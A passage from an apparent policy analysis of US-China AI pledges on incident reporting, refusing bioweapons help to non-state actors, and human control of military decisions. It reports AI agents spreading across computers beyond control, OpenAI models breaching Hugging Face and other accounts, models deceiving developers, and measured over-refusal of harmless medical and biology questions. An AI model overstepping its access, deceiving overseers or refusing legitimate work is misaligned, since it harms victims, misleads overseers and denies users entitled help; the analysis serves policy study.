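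The deadlines are better suited to regulation than to managing a crisis. In the earlier example of an agent that doubled its reach every hour, a Chinese operator's four-hour report would arrive when the agent controlled 8,000 computers. A report after 72 hours would be far too late. China's measures also cover harm to networks and data in general, so a Chinese laboratory that lost control of a model without such harm might not have to report it.

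The United States must also get incident reports from the states to Washington, because it still has no comprehensive federal AI law and California's emergency office should not conduct relations with Beijing. SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports to the federal government, but Arnold and Llerena criticise limits in some state laws on sharing companies' assessments of the models they use internally. A possible model for sharing information abroad is the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission and member states share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed confidentiality agreements.

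A bilateral duty would require states to report incidents to a foreign government, including accidents that government might mistake for an attack. None of the rules in the table uses that risk as a reason to report. The duty would also bind the two states themselves. Laws aimed at developers do not cover a military command that nearly boards a ship because of a chatbot's mistake, and mistakes of that kind may be the most likely to start a conflict.

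### The Hugging Face breach

A developer can learn about its own AI incident after the victim does, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when its models breached Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

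OpenAI (2026) made its role public on 21 July and said it had told a software maker about a flaw in its product that the incident had exposed. A week later it disclosed that the incident had also involved accounts on four other services, and promised to keep notifying service owners directly. The FBI had heard about the breach before OpenAI noticed it, according to a Reuters report cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). None of these sources mentions a notice to the Chinese government, and no agreement required one.

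State law did not require a report either. Mission Local reported that a California emergency official told legislators in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require physical injury or enormous damage. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought that last condition was the hardest to meet. New York and Illinois use the same definition. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

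If the breach had qualified, the deadline would have depended on the date it was counted from. A 72-hour deadline counted from 20 July would have expired on 23 July and a 15-day one on 4 August, both after OpenAI's public statement. But an OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May without understanding what it meant. A 15-day deadline counted from then would have expired in mid-June, about four weeks before the breach.

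OpenAI's disclosures got it into trouble. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and California sued in November, seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. The comparison with Omicron is only partly fair, because California is suing over the breach itself and accuses the company of withholding information from investigators. Another company could as easily conclude that OpenAI should have disclosed more as that it should have disclosed less.

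The follow-up that OpenAI invited from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, covered only 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to judge how well the company's safeguards had worked, Mission Local reported. A foreign government could expect to see less. In September OpenAI also began voluntarily reporting worrying model behaviour, starting with six cases from the previous six months, as set out in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Chinese laboratories can read these reports as easily as American ones can, but OpenAI chooses what to leave out.

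The trigger determines whether a bilateral duty would have covered the breach. Xiao's list would have included it as unexpected behaviour by a frontier model. A trigger limited to cross-border harm probably would not have, since both companies were American, unless one of the four other services was Chinese. The narrower duty is the one worth keeping even if the other side defects, but it would probably have missed the best-known AI incident of the year. Beijing would have lost little, because an official notice could have reached it on 20 July at the earliest, one day before OpenAI announced the breach publicly.

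Another incident supports the duty better. Mission Local reported that in September, Reuters tied OpenAI to a previously undisclosed episode in May that affected a German website. If the website had been Chinese, even the narrow trigger would have applied. Without the duty, Beijing would have waited about four months to learn the cause from a news agency. The duty could have removed only the part of that wait that came after OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

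## Refusing to help non-state actors build biological weapons

A model that refuses to help a terrorist reveals almost nothing to a rival government, whereas an accident report may reveal something useful. But a pledge to refuse is weakened if people refused by an American model can try a Chinese one.

### What the pledge would cover

Neither government has published a text for such a pledge. A workable version would commit each state to ensuring that AI models developed under its jurisdiction give no meaningful help with biological weapons to anyone who isn't acting for a government. Help is meaningful if it makes success noticeably more likely than a search engine and a library would. A model could still explain how vaccines work or why an epidemic spread.

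The pledge would not cover state programmes, which the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already bans. Both countries have joined the convention, but it has no routine inspections, and each government has publicly questioned the other's compliance. A pledge about non-state users avoids that dispute because neither side would have to open a laboratory to inspectors or give up anything it openly seeks.

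Negotiators would need to choose carefully what to compare a model with when judging its biological risk. Reflection AI rated the biological risk of its American open-weight model as "Limited" because the model added nothing material to what comparable open models already offered (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). That standard is reasonable for a single company, which cannot undo other companies' releases, but it would be a poor one between two states because once one permissive model was released, every later model of the same ability would pass. If the pledge instead compares models with the internet alone, the standard stays the same when the rival defects.

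### How developers keep models from helping

Developers can start by removing documents about weapons from the training data. Reflection AI filtered duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data out of Beam's training data, and plans to add filters for particular harms in later models. Beam's biological safeguards therefore depend mostly on refusal training.

In refusal training, a developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Rewarding refusals too much teaches the model to decline everything that sounds alarming. Reflection AI saw this happen while training the model that taught Beam its safety behaviour. One stage raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3 percent but cut answers to harmless ones by 10.5 percent. A later stage reversed about half of the increase in refusals and most of the drop in answers.

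Many companies add classifiers, separate AI models that read each question and draft answer and block the dangerous ones. A company can update a classifier without retraining the main model. It can also check its customers and give verified scientists more access. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological knowledge for this purpose. It proposes that models refuse to discuss a narrow set of the most dangerous topics with any general user, discuss sensitive research topics only with verified scientists, and answer everyone's questions about everything else.

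The last safeguard is screening DNA orders, which happens outside the model. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who is buying. This works equally well whichever country's model the buyer consulted, so it remains useful even if the rival's models refuse nothing.

### What the safeguards cost

Wrong refusals are the drawback that researchers have measured best. Marshall and colleagues gave 52 models 144 harmless biology questions, many of them deliberately close to sensitive topics. Most models answered more than 98 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused more of the high-risk requests than any other model, answered only 76.3 percent of the harmless ones. Most of its wrong refusals were on the questions close to sensitive topics, so it was not refusing to discuss biology in general.

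Doctors and medical researchers can fare worse. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June with filters on sensitive biology. The model refused 17.4 percent of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam and 1,115 of 1,122 rare-disease cases. Two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused almost none of either. When Fable 5 answered, it was at least as accurate as the others on nearly every test.

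According to Anthropic's documentation, an older model takes over when the filters block a request, but Okonkwo and colleagues found no sign of this in 1,945 refusals. A working fallback would prevent much of the harm from blocked requests, because a doctor would get a slightly weaker answer instead of none.

The filters make more mistakes on harder science. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's account of its first system, reports that the classifiers wrongly blocked 1.50 percent of questions in an easier chemistry test and 26.05 percent in a harder one. Larger classifiers made fewer mistakes. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a similar spread among Claude models screening biological sequences. Sonnet 5 refused 37.6 percent of the harmless sequences and Opus 4.8 refused 6.6 percent, although they refused similar shares of the toxins.

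These differences suggest that careful engineering can reduce the burden without giving up much protection. In the clearest case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of high-risk requests refused rose from 45.5 to 73.5 percent between May and July 2026, while answers to harmless questions barely changed.

Computing costs have also fallen. Anthropic's first classifiers added 23.7 percent to the cost of running a model, and in January 2026 the company described a redesign that added about 1 percent. The burden of customer checks is harder to estimate. A scientist at a large university can prove her identity in minutes, but someone at a small company or a foreign laboratory may wait much longer, and refusal tests do not measure that delay.

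### How much models help beginners

This effort is wasted if models give weapon-builders little help. The largest laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found no clear effect. In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks resembling the production of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent).

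So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Participants with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and generally got further before failing. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The developers had switched off the safety classifiers for the trial, so safeguards do not explain the weak result.

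AI helped beginners a lot with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 beginners difficult biological problems, some lasting up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often did better alone than when beginners used them. Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

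Two smaller studies add little evidence. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees without laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. The study was too small for this difference to be statistically significant.

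Reflection AI gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, and one Kimi user earned about 85 percent of that group's points. The company concluded that neither model materially helped beginners, but the study had no group without AI, so it can only compare the two models.

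Earlier null results are consistent with the laboratory trial. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an OpenAI test with 100 participants and an exercise by the research organisation RAND, neither of which found that AI gave a significant advantage over the internet.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the notebooks and chat records from the large trial and found that the novices' lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire only by practice, explained only part of the result. In one task, 56 people with AI seemed to have chosen the right materials, but only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked. The others had often been given bad advice by a model. Twelve people succeeded, or 41 percent of those 29, so poor technique explained fewer of the failures than it had seemed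 to. The models of 2026 no longer make the same mistakes.

The null result is thus good evidence about mid-2025 models but weak evidence about today's. Some specialists never found the older results reassuring. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued that models could already guide motivated users. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

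The trials may also have studied the wrong people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that users with some university training in biology may gain more than beginners, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Governments would learn more from repeating the large trial with current models and a group of biology graduates than from another test on paper.

Even a capable plotter faces other obstacles. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) uses a database of 89 biological plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent. Only 23 of those plots led to the use of an agent.

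### What happens when users switch

Suppose the chance of a serious biological attack is p₁ = 1 percent a year if models help anyone who asks, and p₀ = 0.2 percent if no model helps. Let s be the share of malicious users who move to Chinese models when American ones refuse, and suppose that Chinese models would help them just as well. If only the United States keeps the pledge, the risk falls by

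**(1 − s)(p₁ − p₀)**

If 70 percent of these users switch, the risk falls by 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 percentage points, to 0.76 percent. If China then refuses too, switching no longer helps them, and the risk falls by another 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 points, to 0.2 percent.

| Share who switch (s) | Fall in yearly risk if only the US refuses | Further fall if China refuses too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 points | 0 |
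| 0.3 | 0.56 points | 0.24 points |
| 0.7 | 0.24 points | 0.56 points |
| 0.95 | 0.04 points | 0.76 points |
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 points |

In the bottom row, refusing alone does nothing to prevent an attack, unlike in the chicken game over escaped AI agents, where one country's effort protected both.

These probabilities are illustrative, and the gap between p₁ and p₀ may be too wide. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that if a repeat of the large trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would only double. If models double the risk from 0.5 to 1 percent, refusing alone at s = 0.7 lowers it by 0.15 percentage points instead of 0.24.

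The share, s, also has to be weighted by how dangerous each user is. A teenager who asks a chatbot for a weapon and gives up when it refuses adds very little to the risk, while a trained biologist with a plan adds far more and is much more likely to try another model. So s could be 0.9 even if only half of all malicious users switched.

### Open-weight models and their safeguards

Open-weight models, which include many of China's best, raise s because people can run them privately, without identity checks, monitoring or classifiers. A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but people can retrain it until it stops refusing.

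Many open models hardly need retraining. Marshall and colleagues sent 52 models 398 high-risk requests that a model should refuse when they come from a general user.

| Model | Developer's country | Weights | High-risk requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | Closed | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (July) | United States | Closed | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.20 (July) | United States | Closed | 68.0% |
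| GPT-5.5 (July) | United States | Closed | 52.3% |
| GPT-oss 120B | United States | Open | 47.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | China | Open | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | China | Open | 5.6% |

No open model refused more than GPT-oss 120B. DeepSeek-V3.1 usually answered 379 of the 398 requests, and adding five other permissive models raised the total only to 388. A malicious user therefore needs only one lenient model. The test counts even wrong or incomplete answers, so it measures how willing a model is to help, not how useful its help would be.

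Reflection AI tested 13 open models with the same requests in November. The three that refused most often were American: Meta's Muse Glimmer (77.1 percent), Beam (64.6 percent) and GPT-oss 120B (61.3 percent). All eight Chinese models refused 35.9 percent or less, as did two others, including Nemotron 3 Ultra from the American company Nvidia. GPT-oss 120B scored 14 points higher here than in the earlier test, which used different judges and settings, so small differences between models mean little.

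US government tests found a gap in the same direction. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), examined GLM-5.2 in July and found that it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models used for comparison, but was potentially harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese open models. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, notes that CAISI issued five reports on Chinese models between January 2025 and August 2026. The CNAS author calls the models' safeguards consistently weak and wants the United States to "go on offense" against China's developers, which would make a joint pledge harder to negotiate.

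American models are part of the problem too. In July 2026, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together answered about 60 percent of the high-risk requests. GPT-5.5's refusal rate had fallen from 67.2 to 52.3 percent within weeks. A person whom Claude refuses can turn to another American model instead of a Chinese one, and such switching would also weaken an American pledge that bound only the most careful company.

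Suppose already downloaded models would satisfy half of the users who switch. At s = 0.7, China's refusal would then lower the risk by 0.28 points instead of 0.56. The share of users who are satisfied with old models should shrink as newer models improve, which is a reason to start refusing before open models become more capable.

### Why refusing alone may still pay

Someone who switches to an open Chinese model usually gets the abilities of an older frontier model. In April 2026 CAISI judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, and in July it put GLM-5.2 level with an American model released six months earlier. A delay of six or eight months gives governments time to improve DNA screening and prepare vaccines, but it offers less protection against knowledge that open models already have. In Reflection AI's test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous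 pathogens, all 13 open models scored between 48 and 61 percent, while 31 percent was enough to beat the typical human expert.

A company that runs its own model can also catch people who try that model first. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counted five cases and stressed that no law had required the company to act. If nobody follows up on a refusal, a dangerous person may move to a model that isn't monitored. The pledge would be worth more if companies also had to report serious cases to the police.

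Liability gives a developer a reason to refuse even if s = 1. If its model coached an attacker, the company could face lawsuits and prosecution, and arguing that a Chinese model would have done the same would be a poor defence. The country as a whole gains less from avoiding this liability, because compensation paid by an American company to American victims stays within the country. But the country would still avoid some of the political damage. In *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, Castro (2025), an American writing in the state newspaper China Daily, warned that a major misuse of AI would bring a global backlash and pressure for sweeping restrictions.

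The strongest reply is that refusing is cheap. Suppose an attack would cost the United States $500 billion. At s = 0.7, refusing alone is worth 0.0024 × $500 billion, or $1.2 billion a year. If American developers spend $20 billion a year running their models and the classifiers add 1 percent, the classifiers cost $200 million a year. Assume also that wrong refusals cost doctors and biologists $150 million, and that American companies lose $50 million to Chinese competitors that refuse less. The pledge then costs $400 million a year, for a net gain of $800 million, and would break even at s = 0.9.

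That result depends heavily on how well the safeguards work. If the classifiers added 23.7 percent to computing, as Anthropic's first version did, the extra computing alone would cost $4.74 billion, more than the pledge could earn even if nobody switched. If wrong refusals cost $1 billion instead of $150 million, as could happen if hospitals face the refusal rates that Okonkwo and colleagues measured, the pledge would lose $50 million at s = 0.7.

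If the total cost were between $1.2 billion and $4 billion, the pledge would be a stag hunt, worth keeping only if China kept it too. Better filters can bring the cost below that range without China's help. A narrower pledge can do the same, because most wrong refusals occur at the edge of the forbidden topics, while most of the danger lies well inside it.

### Resolution 1540 and China's position

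Both countries already have a legal duty that resembles this pledge. In April 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member. States must not give "any form of support" to non-state actors that try to acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also pass and enforce laws against such attempts and against helping them, and control related materials. The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or organisation not acting under a state's lawful authority.

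Each country has this duty even if its rival does not fulfill it. If China failed to stop a company from supplying terrorists, the United States would still have to stop American companies from doing so.

The resolution has large gaps as a rule for AI. It does not mention software that gives advice, and it leaves each state to decide which laws are "appropriate" and "effective". A government could argue that a general-purpose model is more like a library than an accomplice. The committee that oversees the resolution collects national reports and offers help, but it cannot punish anyone. A pledge could partly close these gaps by stating that both governments count meaningful help from a model as assistance that their laws must prevent.

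Chinese officials have recognised the danger. In a framework published in September 2024, TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, warned that AI could greatly reduce the expertise people need to design and make biological weapons. It told developers to keep sensitive data about such weapons out of training. In a second version in 2025, it named extremist groups and terrorists among those who might benefit. Chinese scientists went further in March 2024, when Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and others joined Western colleagues in Beijing to declare that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.

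GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) adds that a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia requires tests for extreme risks before release. The paper concludes that almost no government disputes the biological danger. The low refusal rates of Chinese models suggest that agreement on the risk has not yet changed what most Chinese developers release.

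Open release will be the hardest subject to negotiate. Brookings expects Beijing to see pressure to restrict open models as a way of holding back Chinese companies. Washington would also struggle to demand such restrictions, since its own AI Action Plan of July 2025 praised the "geostrategic value" of open models. American negotiators would have a better chance if they asked China to apply its own committee's advice about filtering training data. Filtering holds up better than refusal training once a model has been downloaded, because the model contains less dangerous knowledge for a user to recover. It also lets Chinese companies keep publishing their models, and American testers could check the results themselves.

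## Keeping humans in charge of nuclear and other military decisions

An American president can keep control of American nuclear weapons whatever China does. That makes a promise about nuclear launch easier to keep alone than American safeguards against terrorists, whose benefits permissive Chinese models can partly undo. Limits on drones and air defences depend much more on what the rival does, because those weapons are used directly against its forces.

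### What the leaders agreed in Lima and Shenzhen

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the "need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). On military AI in general, they stressed only that countries should develop it in "a prudent and responsible manner". Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made the nuclear statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary echoed the statement, so both governments are on record affirming human control.

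Bessent gave the fullest account of the Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 in an interview with CNBC. He described the understanding in three ways, which AsiaOne quotes.

| Bessent's words | Actions covered | What the words require |
|---|---|---|
| Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | All | Some human involvement |
| AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | Major ones | No full autonomy at any stage |
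| "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | The start of major ones | Some human involvement in the launch |

Beijing does not appear to have confirmed any of these versions. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should cooperate to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account presents this as Xi's own view and does not mention weapons or military decisions. It does say "the two sides agreed" on a planned programme for improving relations, so the drafters could have used the same words for military AI. The three-way statement with Putin, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but does not mention AI.

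A week later, a reporter asked Chinese defence ministry spokesperson Chen Xi whether China would welcome a visit by the US defence secretary. Chen replied that China was willing to carry out the two presidents' "important consensus" but did not describe it (China's Ministry of National Defense, *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录*, 2026).

The ministry had already stated its own position on 24 September, when a reporter asked about the American military's use of AI. Another spokesperson, Jiang Bin, said that humans should lead in military uses of AI and that weapons should always remain under human control, Sina Finance reported. Taken literally, this is stricter than Bessent's wording because it covers every weapon. But Jiang spoke two months before Shenzhen, was commenting on American conduct, and made no promise to the United States.

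### Why a state wants a person to decide on a nuclear launch

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was watching for American missiles from a bunker south of Moscow. A new satellite system reported one launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

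Petrov knew things that the satellite system did not take into account, such as what an American first strike would probably look like. American warning displays also failed in June 1980, when a faulty computer chip made them show missiles that did not exist, and officers had to work out that the numbers made no sense. Engineers could simulate such failures when testing an automatic launch system, but they have no records of real missile attacks between nuclear powers to test it on, so they could not know how it would respond to the next strange signal.

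Leaders also want to keep their choices open. Even after an attack has begun, a president may want to spare the enemy's cities or negotiate a halt. The Chinese Communist Party closely guards its command of the armed forces, and its leaders would have good reason to distrust a machine that could start a nuclear war without them.

The Pentagon adopted this rule two years before Xi agreed to it. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review required a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that the nuclear pledge is worth keeping even if China does not keep it.

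### The case for automatic retaliation

Some strategists think a human decision could come too late. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States should consider an AI system able to order retaliation. A missile launched from China would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take less than 15 minutes. An enemy might therefore hope to kill the president before he could respond. If retaliation were automatic, the enemy could no longer expect to prevent it by killing the president.

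Retaliation would not save the people whom the first strike had killed, so the benefit of automation has to come from making an attack less likely. Let f be the yearly chance of a false alarm that would cause an automatic system to fire, and m the share of those alarms on which a human would also fire by mistake. Let d be the amount by which automation lowers the yearly chance of a surprise attack. If an accidental war and a surprise attack would be equally bad, human control is safer when

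**f(1 − m) > d**

Suppose f is 1 percent and m is 10 percent. Removing the human then adds 0.9 percentage points to the yearly risk of war. If the chance of a surprise attack is 0.2 percent a year, automation can lower it by at most 0.2 points, so human control is much safer. If automation prevented only a tenth of surprise attacks, it would make the country safer only if such false alarms occurred less than once in about 4,500 years. These figures are illustrative, but no government could test a system long enough to show that its false alarms were that rare.

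Designers can make false alarms less dangerous by having the system wait for nuclear explosions instead of warnings. The Soviet Union built such a system, Perimeter, in the 1980s. Once leaders switched it on in a crisis, it checked for explosions on Soviet soil and for a loss of contact with the high command. According to retired Soviet officers, a small crew in a deep bunker still had to order the launch. The officers say planners considered a fully automatic version but rejected it, even though the government greatly feared a surprise attack.

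The United States can also ensure retaliation without automating it. It has 14 submarines that carry nuclear missiles, and an attacker could not expect to find all of those at sea. A president can also authorise surviving commanders to order a response, so a human would still make the decision. Automation would therefore add little to American deterrence.

The question is harder for China, which has a smaller arsenal and fewer missile submarines. Its leaders might fear that an American strike would destroy most of their weapons. But an automatic launch order is useless if the missiles have been destroyed, so launchers that are harder to find would help China more. Automation could keep the missiles from being destroyed only by launching them before the attack arrived, when a false alarm would be most dangerous.

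If China secretly automated its launch decisions, the United States would have even more reason to keep a human in charge of its own. A president might recognise a single stray missile as an accident, whereas two automatic systems could turn it into a full war within minutes. The nuclear pledge is therefore worth keeping even if China breaks it.

However, the pledge protects less than its wording suggests. Petrov's job was to judge warnings, not to decide whether to launch. A government could give that job to AI and still keep the Lima pledge, leaving its leader a few minutes to question a false alarm that the AI had reported with high confidence. AI could also catch false alarms by comparing many sensors, so banning it from warning systems might do more harm than good. A better addition would be a promise that a person will check every warning against a second, independent system.

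### Why limits on the battlefield cost more

In ordinary combat, a side that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Suppose 200 attack drones reach an American base over five minutes. An operator who needs 15 seconds to check a target and approve a shot can deal with 20 of them. Ten operators could handle all 200 only if they divided the work perfectly and their links to the guns never failed. Software could start firing at each drone as soon as it came into range.

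Jamming makes the problem worse. A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link, and an enemy who blocks it can make the drone miss or crash. In a 2025 report on autonomous warfare in Ukraine, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated that autonomous navigation raised drones' success rate from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. A military that gave up autonomous navigation while its rival kept it might need around five times as many drones to hit the same number of targets.

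A military can keep much of that advantage while keeping humans in control, because a pilot can choose the target before the link fails and let the drone steer itself for the last stretch. Keeping humans in control sacrifices far more of the advantage if a human must approve the attack at the last moment, or if the drone has to search for targets where no signal reaches it.

Requiring human approval has some benefits for the side that does it, because machines can mistakenly hit friendly forces and civilians. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft returning from Iraq, killing both crew. The Patriot's computer had identified the plane as an incoming missile, and the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Better checks might have saved the crew. But a commander facing a real missile could lose a ship by taking another minute,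 and an American destroyer carries about 300 sailors.

A pledge to have a person approve every strike would therefore probably fail the test in a war between the United States and China. The pledge would have real benefits, but the compliance cost (c) would include slower defences, and the exposure (x) would include every battle that China won because its weapons could fire without human approval. Both countries might prefer that neither relied on such weapons, but that would not help a country that gave them up alone. Bessent's claim that human involvement has nothing to do with competition is convincing for nuclear launch but much less so for air defence.

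### What both militaries are building

Neither military is acting as if it had agreed to give up autonomous weapons. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone efforts together. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo signed 11 days after the Shenzhen meeting sets a target for the command to start work by 1 October 2027.

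China displayed uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground vehicles at a military parade in September 2025. According to China's Ministry of National Defense, the country's air force plans to bring more than 60 pieces of equipment to the Zhuhai air show this month, with a section on unmanned combat. An uncrewed weapon may still have a remote pilot, so such displays do not show how much of the decision-making is automated.

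At the same briefing, a reporter asked about Taiwanese media reports that Taiwan plans to build 1,320 explosive drone boats by the end of 2031. Chen dismissed the threat, and later said that China never engages in arms races. But whatever the United States had promised, a Chinese naval officer who expected to meet dozens of these boats at once would want guns that could respond without waiting for an operator.

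A wider agreement is still some way off. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November, two days after Trump and Xi met, to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement (The Science Diplomat, 2026, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*). The United States and China can keep developing these weapons while the experts work.

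### What "major" and "involved" could mean

More than a week after the Shenzhen meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). How much a country would give up by honoring it depends heavily on what it means for humans to be "involved".

| A human is "involved" if | Example | Cost of keeping the pledge alone |
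|---|---|---|
| A leader approves the operation | A general orders a week of strikes and software picks every target | Almost none |
| A commander sets the limits | An officer lets drones attack tanks in one area for two hours | Small, unless targets move outside the limits |
| An operator approves each strike | A person looks at every target before a drone fires | High against jamming or a large attack |

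Both militaries could accept the loosest meaning of the pledge without changing much, since human leaders still decide whether to start wars. A state that kept this version would give up almost nothing and risk little if its rival defected, but it would also gain little. This version passes the test only because the state does about as well by keeping it as by breaking it. The near-boarding of a Chinese vessel after a chatbot's false report would not have breached it, since officers were involved in the decision throughout.

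The word "major" is similarly open to interpretation. A government could split a large attack among several drone swarms and call each one a minor attack. A minor action can also start a large war. If an American drone near Taiwan fired on a single Chinese patrol boat, lawyers might not call that a major military action, but Chinese commanders could still respond with missiles.

Governments have used narrow definitions in this field before. In 2018 China called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its definition covered only weapons with several unusual features, including being impossible to stop once started and killing indiscriminately. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so the ban would have restricted China very little.

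These gaps also make breaches hard to identify. Suppose American engineers recover a Chinese drone after an attack and find software that can choose targets without help. The drone could have acted alone, but an operator may have approved the strike before losing contact with it. The proof would be in Chinese command records, which China would be very unlikely to hand over during a war. Even with the records, the two sides could disagree about whether the attack was major.

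Negotiators could write a narrower pledge that is more likely to be accepted. Each side could promise that in peacetime none of its weapons will fire first at the other's ships or aircraft unless a person has approved that shot, with an exception for shooting down incoming missiles. Waiting for approval does less harm before fighting has begun, and each side would lower its own risk of starting a war by accident. Each could also more easily tell when something had gone wrong, because an unexplained first shot in peacetime would be obvious even if its cause was not. American and Chinese officers already have a forum where they could discuss such a rule. They met in Shanghai on 18–20 November to review their code for safe encounters at sea and in the air, and settled the topics for next year's working group.

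## What a promise adds when each side would act anyway

If a state gains by keeping a pledge whatever its rival does, it would also gain by doing the same thing without a pledge. Critics can therefore object that such pledges are empty because they lack additionality, meaning that they do not change what the state would have done anyway.

The nuclear pledge is the clearest example. As Brookings pointed out, neither Biden nor Xi made human control over nuclear weapons depend on the other doing the same. Their officials negotiated when and how to announce the policy, not whether to follow it. Brookings recommends this as a model for later understandings on AI, but a critic could argue from the same facts that the statement achieved nothing.

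The illustrative testing pledge is also worth less if the country might have tested its models anyway. The $50 million came from comparing a country that tests its models with one that doesn't. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the United States would test without a pledge, and the pledge raises this to 95 percent. The pledge is then worth 0.05 × $50 million, or $2.5 million a year. If the pledge raised the chance from 50 percent to 95 percent, it would be worth $22.5 million a year. A pledge adds most when a state has good reasons to act but might fail to, perhaps because its companies resist or because no official has made the problem a priority.

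Even if a pledge changes neither side's testing, each government might still learn something about the other from it, or the pledge might make later dealings between them easier.

### Learning what the other side does

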